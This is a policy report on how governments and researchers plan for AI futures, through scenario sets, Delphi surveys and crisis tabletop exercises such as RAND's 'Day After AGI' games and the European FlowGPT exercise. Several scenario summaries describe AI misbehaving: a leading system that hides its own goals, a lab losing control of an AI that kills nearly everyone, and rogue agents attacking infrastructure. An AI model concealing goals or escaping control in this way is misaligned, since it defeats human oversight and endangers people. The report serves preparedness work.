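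The incident channel will need a lot of technical work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Reports to CAISI are voluntary, so if a company did not report an incident, the US government might have nothing to pass on. Scientists who meet unofficially could draft a shared definition of an incident for officials to accept or change.

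On November 20, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, so it is unclear what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves a machine's list of targets is "involved".

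The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but neither government seems to have announced a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

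## Written scenarios of AI's future

The warning channel that Washington and Beijing have planned would have to work in a crisis without precedent. Some officials preparing for such a crisis test their plans against written scenarios. Herman Kahn developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, to think about nuclear war. Companies became interested after the oil firm Shell worked through a scenario in which oil prices rose suddenly, shortly before they did so in 1973.

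### From two uncertainties to four futures

Planners start with a decision and a date, for example whether to adopt a rule that should still make sense in 2030. They list the factors that could affect how the decision turns out and set aside those that are nearly certain, because they will be the same in every future. From the rest they choose the two that matter most and are hardest to predict, and for each they describe two outcomes that are far apart but believable. Combining the outcomes gives four futures. The planners then write a short history of how the world reached each one, which sometimes shows that a combination makes no sense. Finally, they test the plan in every future, revise it where it fails and agree on early signs that would indicate which future is developing.

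Suppose a government wants to require developers to submit every highly capable model for a 30-day official review before release, a compulsory version of the American scheme. The possible futures differ in how fast models improve and in whether few or many developers hold the best ones. For easy comparison, assume that "few" means three and "many" means 30, and that each developer releases one major model a year if progress is slow and one every two months if it is fast.

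| Future | Reviews a year | Reviews under way on a typical day | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, few firms | 3 | Usually none | Testers have time to spare and the delay costs little, but years may pass without an alarming result, and the budget becomes hard to defend |
| Slow progress, many firms | 30 | 2 or 3 | Testers can cope, but some developers are abroad and ignore the rule, and the skills that worry officials are already widely available |
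| Fast progress, few firms | 18 | 1 or 2 | Each review matters a great deal, and takes up half the time before the same firm's next model |
| Fast progress, many firms | 180 | About 15 | Testers fall behind, and one unreviewed release can undo the delay imposed on everyone else |

The review is most valuable when progress is fast and three firms hold the best models, because testers can then see nearly everything that matters. With 30 developers, it mainly delays the ones that obey it. Even in the first scenario, a company could use a new model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, because the 30-day review would begin only when it wanted to sell the model. The government could close this gap by starting the review when the company first uses the model internally.

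A government that had done this exercise might still adopt the rule, but apply it only to the leading developers and let the testers change the 30-day period without a new law. It would also fund measures that help in all four futures, such as automated tests that shorten each review and early warnings for the people who repair software in hospitals and banks.

Officials could judge the speed of progress by tracking how long a task models can complete unaided, how quickly that length doubles, and how much time passes between one developer's major releases. They could judge concentration by counting the developers within six months of the leader and measuring how far the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones. These signs are useful only if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to them. For example, the government might agree to move testers from reviews to defence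 if downloadable models stay within three months of the leaders for half a year.

### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures brings together people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Stuart Russell of Berkeley chairs it with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, an official in the German chancellor's office. In its first year the group used scenario exercises and a survey of its members to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD (2024). The group's scenarios also went to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group about how the world might govern AI. In November 2024 the experts agreed to concentrate on scenarios, which they thought they could do better than other bodies.

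On March 17, 2025, Schönstein presented a plan with four levels of AI capability: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative one. Participants broadly agreed that these covered the plausible range, but some objected that the levels differed only in how capable AI became. They thought officials could draw few lessons without knowing who would control the systems and how widely people would use them. Others replied that scenarios have to leave out most details to be comparable. The group decided to describe capabilities first and add the context later.

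The experts also disagreed about the target year. The plan looked ahead to 2035, but some participants said that AI could advance extremely fast and that policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030. The group agreed that considering several dates, including 2027, 2030 and 2035, would be useful, according to the OECD (2025). The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, so the summary does not name the objectors.

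Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues published the resulting working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in February 2026. They turned the four levels into four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and scored AI in each scenario on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects. They also estimated the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete at least half the time by mid-2030. Their estimates are 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

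Hobbs and colleagues originally meant to judge how likely each of the four scenarios was, but they gave no probabilities because they thought the evidence was too weak to rule any of them out. Their interviewees mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but had little confidence in their predictions. Without probabilities, the scenarios give little help to a finance ministry that can prepare for only one or two futures.

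The lowest scenario, in which progress stalls, was out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. By February, METR had measured models completing software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, three times the length that scenario allowed for 2030. The experts who had wanted a nearer date were right that such work ages quickly.

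### Five futures for British policy teams

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) made its first set of AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published them in April 2025. More than 70 experts took part. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They discarded the self-contradictory ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office also asked members of the public for their views on the results, according to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

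By 2026 AI had advanced so much that GO-Science rewrote all five of its scenarios, working with AISI and the technology department. The new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on June 15, 2026, is built around six uncertainties: capability, who has access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
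| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Employers give AI limited freedom, few jobs disappear and defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Many companies and countries compete at the top, and attackers mostly outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | People stay involved in decisions, allies agree on safety standards and the economy booms |
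| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Many office workers lose their jobs, while most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at nearly all mental tasks | The US and China race each other, and the leading system hides goals of its own |

GO-Science wrote the scenarios for policy teams in any department, including people with no technical background. It left out possible UK government responses so that a team can add its own policy to each scenario and see what changes. It suggests that teams work backwards from the future they want to the steps needed today, test an existing policy against all five scenarios, or ask what would happen if something everyone relies on failed, such as the official checks on AI systems.

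The health department has adapted the scenarios to its own work. Officials assumed that AI would be highly capable, so they took only the three most advanced scenarios. They extended these further into the future, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI sector about whether the results were credible. Using only three scenarios saved effort, but officials who test a plan only against fast progress may not notice that it wastes money if progress is slow. GO-Science does not say which health policy changed as a result, but it reports that departments have used the first set of scenarios widely and often ask for it.

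The British and OECD scenario sets differ in the slowest AI progress they include. GO-Science dropped an earlier scenario called "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively, and even its lowest capability score for 2030 describes systems much stronger than those of 2026. The OECD set, by Hobbs and colleagues, kept a future in which progress stops, and it has aged less well on this point.

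None of the five British futures combines the fastest progress with wide access to the best models, the conditions under which a 30-day review fails in the worked example. There may be a good reason for this, since training the best models is expensive and fast progress probably favours a few rich firms. But a team that used only the five published futures would not test its rule under the conditions where it works worst.

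### What European experts want and what they expect

A Delphi study asks experts for likelihoods. Panel members answer the same questions anonymously, see how the group answered and then answer again, so they can change their minds without deferring to the most senior member. A variant called a policy Delphi tries to map disagreements instead of settling them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, published in December 2025, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used a policy Delphi to ask European policymakers, academics, campaigners and business people about the future of AI rules. Twenty-two people answered the first round in spring 2024, and 19 answered the second.

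Respondents rated how likely and how desirable several possible developments were. The two ratings were often opposed, which Ojanen and colleagues call the "desirability-probability gap". Eighteen of 21 wanted strong global governance of AI by 2030, for example through treaties or the UN, but only six of 22 thought it likely. Eighteen of 22 expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next decade, which almost nobody wanted. Respondents also generally wanted new ways for citizens to take part in decisions but thought them unlikely.

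The gap helps officials tell which ideas lack support and which lack a practical way to be carried out. These experts already think treaties would be good, so another report praising treaties would achieve little. Five in six also rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important for keeping the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes. Far fewer said the same of technology-neutral legal wording, which the EU has relied on to keep its laws from becoming outdated.

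Of the 203 people invited, 29 answered at least one round. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so it is unsurprising that four in five respondents opposed relying on industry to regulate itself. The organisers also changed the usual method by asking new questions in the second round, letting new people join, and not showing the panel the full results of the first. The study therefore records what the experts thought in mid-2024, but can't show whether hearing from one another changed anyone's mind.

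### AI 2027, a single detailed story

In April 2025 a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, which describes one possible future almost month by month. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. He was already known for a 2021 scenario covering the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader in 2025 could nearly have mistaken that scenario for a history. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is not a neutral judge because he helped write *AI 2027*.

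AI 2027 is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival close behind. During 2027 its systems go from automating all programming to surpassing people at everything. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on and loses control of its AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people stay in charge. The writers started from the present and worked forward one period at a time, asking what each company and government would do next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 role-play games and on comments from more than 100 people.

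US Vice President J.D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. He is the most senior official known to have done so. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. That worry is central to *AI 2027*, but Vance could easily have had it before reading the scenario.

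Many predictions in *AI 2027* were specific enough to check, and its writers checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the writers judged the real lead to be two months at most.

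Overall, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed in the story. At that rate, something the story places a year after publication would take about 18 months. They averaged the predictions within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75 percent. They also admitted an error in one of their original graphs. Against the corrected graph, models' ability to complete long programming tasks was almost exactly on schedule. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the story's predictions for August 2025 had come true in September.

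The writers pushed back their forecasts during 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that fully automates programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A later update moved the dates slightly closer again. The story therefore misled readers who took 2027 as a firm date, but not those who took from it that AI would soon be doing much of the work of building AI.

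### Writing the story of a policy

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible scenario in which it makes things better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the scenario is acting in their own interest. According to the paper, advocates who can't write such a scenario should worry about their proposal.

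The group gives the example of a story it wanted to write, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI overtakes the best programmers. While writing it, the group realised that neither country could check that the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop that technology. This also changed what it recommends governments do now.

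Its criticism of liability law, which would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, is less convincing because it depends on the future looking like *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from systems that a company runs internally during a race with China. Liability does nothing to help there, but it could matter a great deal in a slower future where the main harm comes from products that companies sell. The writers accept that such disagreements are really about which future is likely, and say one benefit of their method is that it exposes them.

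### How detail misleads

The main objection to stories like this is that each added detail makes a story less likely or, at best, leaves it as likely as before. Suppose a story needs five things to happen in turn, and each is 80 percent likely once the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A sixth such step would lower it to about 26 percent.

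People tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in an experiment, published in 1983, with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations that year. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47 percent against 0.14 percent). The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

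Writing several scenarios does not remove the problem. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes experiments in which experts estimated the chances of different political futures, including the break-up of Canada, before and after thinking through detailed scenarios. Afterwards, their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent, because each scenario they considered had become more believable and they hadn't lowered their estimates for the others. Experts who were open to many points of view were the most affected, although they were usually the better forecasters.

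The usual defense of scenarios is that they are meant for testing plans, not for making predictions. GO-Science says this and declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are. This defense works when officials use a scenario to find weaknesses in a plan. A plan that fails in a future with a 33 percent chance has a real weakness, which officials can fix without expecting that future to happen.

This reply works less well when the repair costs money. Paying £1 million to avoid a £10 million loss makes sense if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent, but not if it is 2 percent. Officials choosing between repairs need at least a rough probability, and without one from the experts they will probably use whichever story they remember best. The reply also fits *AI 2027* badly, because *AI 2027* calls itself a "descriptive forecast" and its writers grade it as one. They acknowledge that writing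 a detailed story can make it feel likelier than it is. To counter this, they recommend writing many scenarios that start and branch differently, and favouring policies that work in most of them.

### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported experiments that tested whether using scenarios changes people's judgement. He asked business students for a low and a high estimate of uncertain quantities, far enough apart that they felt confident the true figure would lie between the two. After the students worked with several scenarios, they gave new estimates, and their ranges were generally wider. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow and the true figure falls outside them more often than they expect. But when the scenarios were too extreme to believe, the ranges did not widen and could shrink.

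Schoemaker concluded that scenarios use one error to correct another. Most planners are too sure of the future they expect, and vivid stories make unlikely futures seem more likely than they are, which can bring planners closer to a sensible degree of doubt. His experiments measured only the width of the ranges participants gave, and they were students with nothing at stake.

In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and three colleagues reported three field experiments that came closer to real decisions. Experts who plan freight transport judged proposed long-term investments in infrastructure such as roads and ports, worked with one or more scenarios, and then judged the investments again. They tended to rate an investment higher if it did well in the scenario they had used and lower if it did badly. Those who used several scenarios came to prefer options that they could adapt later. Contrary to what Schoemaker's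 results suggested, using scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident in their judgements.

If AI officials react in the same way, a team that reads only *AI 2027* will lean towards policies that suit a race between two countries and a handful of firms. A team that works through several futures should be more willing to choose a review rule whose length and scope it can change. The transport planners, however, already knew a great deal about freight before they read a scenario. An official who is new to AI has less knowledge with which to judge a vivid story, and may be more easily swayed by it.

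## Crisis simulations for officials

Players in a tabletop exercise have to make decisions with colleagues before more news arrives, whereas someone reading a written scenario can think alone and stop at any time. Armies have used such exercises to rehearse wars for two centuries, and governments use them to prepare for floods, epidemics and power cuts. Researchers began designing exercises about AI in the late 2010s, and senior officials have since started to take part in them.

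### Two turns at a cabinet table

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with AISI and Mila, and the designers based the crisis on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In each session, 15 to 20 players acted as members of a cabinet.

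They used a method that RAND calls "the Day After". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the American version. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. A facilitator, who plays the chair of the meeting, leads them through a discussion of their goals, their options and the possible consequences. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and the players decide again. At the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. An American session takes two hours, and players don't have to prepare. The designers set the crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead so that players can assume most of the world still works as it does today.

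In the first turn of the European exercise, the cabinet hears that criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer is a national company that the government has publicly supported and funded, so ministers know whom to contact and have some influence over the company's response. They could, for example, press it to block suspicious customers or suspend the model. But acting against the company would mean admitting that their government had failed to oversee it, and would damage what they had treated as a strategic asset.

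Players disagreed about whether the situation counted as a national crisis, since criminals attack companies and hospitals every day and cabinets normally leave that to specialists. Without an agreed threshold, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Nobody in government could reliably test how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment, and the developer had good reason to play down the risk.

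In the second turn, a rival releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safeguards. The government's influence over the first company no longer helps much, because criminals can switch to the new model. Ministers can still protect the likely targets, and players suggested measures such as restricting access to the model and staging mock attacks on critical systems. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks with only a few trusted allies or with many countries, including possible adversaries.

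Because of these difficulties, the players wanted governments to agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis and to review how exposed power grids, hospitals and government systems are. They also wanted their own experts to assess models, and international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They preferred specific, practical warnings to the most exposed organisations over broad public alarms or silence.

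Their last priority was a regular flow of information from developers to government. Players thought public money could secure it, because a ministry that funds a model or buys licences could insist on seeing test results and hearing promptly about misuse. This would work for a company like FlowGPT's developer, but not for a foreign firm that wants nothing from the state. Governments still need better information, since the EU apparently learned of July's Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, but a national cabinet in a crisis would probably have to wait for Brussels to do so.

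### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND runs a much larger series in the United States, named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. In most of the games, players act as the senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. By October 2025 the team had run 52 games in nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series.

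RAND's reports on individual scenarios include *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. The table lists them alongside the Robot Insurgency games.

| Scenario | Games | Crisis | What players wanted |
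|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI in a year; then an American company says it has already built it and asks for government support | A way to check technical claims, and a framework for dealing with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles; the culprits turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls | Quick identification of the attacker, sturdier infrastructure and a plan made beforehand |
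| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Above all, better surveillance and earlier warning of outbreaks |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China stirs up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure | Faster identification of the attacker, and closer work with state officials and allies |

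A fifth report pools 26 games in five other scenarios, two of them about energy. The five reports cover 53 games in total, some of which took place after Girven's count.

Players repeatedly needed information they could not get. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether a company that wanted government help had really built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted to analyse the rogue agents, but many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested a standing arrangement with the companies.

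The identity of the attacker mattered most in Robot Insurgency, because each possible attacker called for a different foreign policy. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further aggression, perhaps against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If the AI was acting alone, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. Because the government could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation, players looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

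In all four Robot Insurgency games, players also recommended setting up a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis. In September 2026, about a year after RAND reported the idea, Washington and Beijing agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. This suggests the players' judgement was good, but both governments had other reasons to want a channel, and there is no public evidence that the games influenced them.

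In two of the games, players disagreed about what the government should ask ordinary people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for recovery.

RAND started the series on its own initiative and paid for most of it from its own income and from gifts. It paid for the Societal Warfare games from its own resources. Funders named in the Robot Insurgency report include Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Funding from people who worry about such risks makes games about catastrophe more likely than games about, say, a faulty benefits system, though it doesn't make the games dishonest.

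### Intelligence Rising, a race between teams

Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere developed the game Intelligence Rising from 2017 onwards. Its players compete, unlike those in RAND's games, who are all on the same side. The first structured version had four teams, two playing states (usually the United States and China) and two playing technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and what the game's facilitators learned.

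Each turn, every team decides how to spend its AI research budget and takes up to two policy actions, which it invents itself. The limit forces leaders to prioritise. A government might use one action to propose a treaty and the other to steal a rival's algorithms, and it may keep either secret. All teams make their choices before they know what the others have done. The facilitator then works out the results from the teams' budgets and their military, diplomatic and cyber strength. Research moves a team towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game can end with one team winning or with every team losing.

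Three facilitators reviewed 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which totalled almost 200 hours. They found that races between companies usually developed and tended to destabilise relations between states. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams generally split into an American and a Chinese bloc, spying was common, and government policy was slow and mostly reacted to events. Good outcomes almost always required agreements between teams that had strong reasons to compete, and these agreements were hard to reach and easy to cheat on.

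The facilitators also wrote that running the game had made them much more worried about a war caused by an AI race, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. It is unclear whether the game caused these changes, because AI was also advancing quickly at the time and relations between Washington and Beijing were poor.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the game's limits. The facilitators helped to design it, ran it and wrote it up, so they could push the story in particular directions, even without meaning to. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. Whenever players did something unexpected, a facilitator had to decide on the spot what happened next. Facilitators filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games. To limit the effects of faulty memory and group pressure, a colleague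 who had not run the games led the review, and each facilitator wrote down answers separately before comparing them, but by then the facilitators had been sharing lessons with one another for years.

Few of the games seem to have been for officials. Groups of colleagues or classmates arranged 38 of them, mostly through word of mouth. These groups came from university courses, think tanks, student societies, AI companies and insurers, and the list of them has no category for government departments. The other five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The facilitators' main findings about how governments behave therefore come largely from players imagining what governments would do.

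### CISA's exercises and playbook

On June 13, 2024, the American cyber defence agency CISA brought more than 50 experts from government and companies to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, through its unit for cooperation with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. They spent four hours working through a simulated cyberattack on a system that used AI, concentrating on who should tell whom and how companies and agencies could respond together. Participants told reporters that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

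CISA then drafted that playbook and tested it in a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. It published the final version in January 2025 and counted about 150 participants across the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and flaws in AI systems. It also explains what CISA may do with the information, which is one of the things companies most often ask before reporting. CISA has also published the scenarios on its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page so that others can run them.

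This is the clearest case of an AI exercise leading to a government document. But CISA had already announced both the document and the second exercise when SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reported on the first, so the exercises could have improved the document but did not prompt it. Comparing the drafts from before and after the second exercise would show how much that exercise improved the text, but CISA's announcement says only that the exercises helped refine it.

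Within months, the agency had much less capacity to use the playbook. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract in time, and the contractor's staff in the unit behind the exercises fell from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. By May 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. The exercises had rehearsed this kind of information sharing. The acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people. Under the federal practices of October 2026, companies are asked to send their voluntary reports about runaway agents to CAISSI and the NSA.

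### What the companies rehearse

AI companies also hold exercises but have published much less about them. Curi (2026) reported on October 9, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

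The executives are preparing for the political reaction as well as the damage. Their planners assumed that Democrats would gain in the midterm elections and then try to shut AI down quickly. They expected the economy's dependence on the AI building boom and the many open models already in circulation to make that difficult. In response, the companies are mainly hurrying to brief members of Congress to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. OpenAI told Curi that its "preparedness exercises" cover a range of scenarios and that it doesn't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

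Briefing Congress before a crisis is sensible, since legislators who first hear the technical details during a blackout will write worse laws. But the companies choose what to tell legislators, and have an interest in steering them away from harsh measures. If the companies' engineers joined an exercise like the European one, ministers could check whether a developer could cut off an attacker within an hour, and the companies would learn how little a cabinet would know during a crisis.

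CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of Congress from two House committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

### What players' agreement proves

When every group of players asks for the same thing, that may only mean that the designers built the game around its absence. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the designers didn't reveal who was behind the attack, and every group wanted a quicker way to find out. Viral Uplift begins with an escaped virus, and players' top priority was surveillance for viruses. The European cabinets had no independent way to judge FlowGPT, and they asked for one. These may all be good ideas, but the games could not show that they would work. No players had the new surveillance system, so they couldn't see whether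 it would catch the virus in time or give officials too many false alarms.

The designers also choose whether to simulate a catastrophe at all. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into" the loss of control over AI because the damage could be so large. That is a fair reason to rehearse it, but officials who spend an afternoon fighting rogue AI agents may leave with a higher estimate of the danger, just as people tend to overestimate the likelihood of scenarios described in detail.

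RAND looked first for players whose offices dealt with AI, then added others who were recommended or had shown an interest, so officials who thought the subject overblown were less likely to take part. Smith and colleagues list who played, which few such reports do. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third game, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The requests of such a group show what think tanks would want in a crisis, and only partly what a cabinet would do.

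Most of the published reports also lack a comparison group, and few organisers have followed up months later to ask whether participants did anything differently. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a similar simulation at a Washington conference in April 2025. The evidence of its effect in the institute's report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), is a participant's remark that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He may well be right, but the remark doesn't show that he learned this from the simulation, because he may already have known it.

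Girven says the aim of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that governments can't write good policy in advance for a technology that nobody can yet define, and will probably make much of their AI policy during crises. Games help when nobody knows which factors matter, because players from different backgrounds notice different ones. Running the same game with several groups shows which concerns only one group raises.

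This is a good defence of using the games to find questions. The most useful results tend to be the ones the designers did not build in. Players of Robot Insurgency did not learn from the briefing that the best response to one suspect would rule out the best response to the other. The European cabinets' reluctance to act against a company they had funded is also useful to know about, since France and Germany both have AI companies they are proud of. However, a government should hesitate to fund a measure just because players liked it.

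RAND plans later runs in which players might start with a quick way of identifying an attacker, or with a draft playbook to criticise, so that the designers can see whether it helps. The designers could test crisis thresholds in the same way. Suppose RAND Europe ran 20 more games and gave ten randomly chosen cabinets an agreed definition of a national crisis. If those ten took their first decision after 20 minutes on average and the others after 50, the definition would have saved time. Outside experts could then judge the decisions, without knowing which cabinets had the definition, to check whether the faster decisions were worse. This would be much stronger evidence than a wish list, though it would still come from a game.

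### Exercise Cygnus

A real crisis is a harder test of an exercise, and Britain's Exercise Cygnus has faced one. In October 2016 the UK government used it to rehearse a severe influenza pandemic over three days. The final report found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to Peters, in *Lloyd*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ. Local planners doubted, for example, that care homes could support all the patients hospitals would need to move out. When Covid-19 arrived a little over three years later, hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes.

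The exercise had found weaknesses, but the government was slow to act on them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which began hearings in 2023, heard that officials had withheld the lessons from local government, although councils in England are responsible for public health and arranging social care. Work on pandemic plans also slowed when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, the inquiry concluded that the country had failed to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks.

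The designers had also picked the wrong disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* report (2024) found that Britain's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with influenza. Officials believed that being "ready for flu" meant being ready for anything, but they virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 struck. A separate programme for rare and dangerous infections routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation, but nobody had planned to use those methods on the scale of a pandemic. Earlier in 2016, health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, in a smaller exercise called Alice, but its lessons did not make it into the pandemic strategy.

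The inquiry recommended that the UK's governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, each government should publish its findings within three months, unless national security prevents it. Within six months it should publish an action plan that says who will do what, according to the summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2024).

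Under these rules, councils could have read the Cygnus findings by January 2017. By April, almost three years before the pandemic, the government would have had to name someone responsible for each lesson. Ministers could still have moved staff to Brexit work, but everyone could have seen which lessons they were postponing. The next exercise would have been due by October 2019, a few months before the virus reached Britain. If its designers had again chosen influenza, better follow-up would have given the country a more thorough influenza plan when it needed one for a coronavirus.

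Christopher Wormald, then the health department's top civil servant, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans". He and other senior British health officials now favour general abilities, such as testing and tracing at scale, that officials can combine to suit whatever disease appears. AI exercises often end with players asking for playbooks. A team that could examine any model within days would have helped the European cabinets in both turns, while a playbook for dealing with a misused national model would have been of little help in the second.

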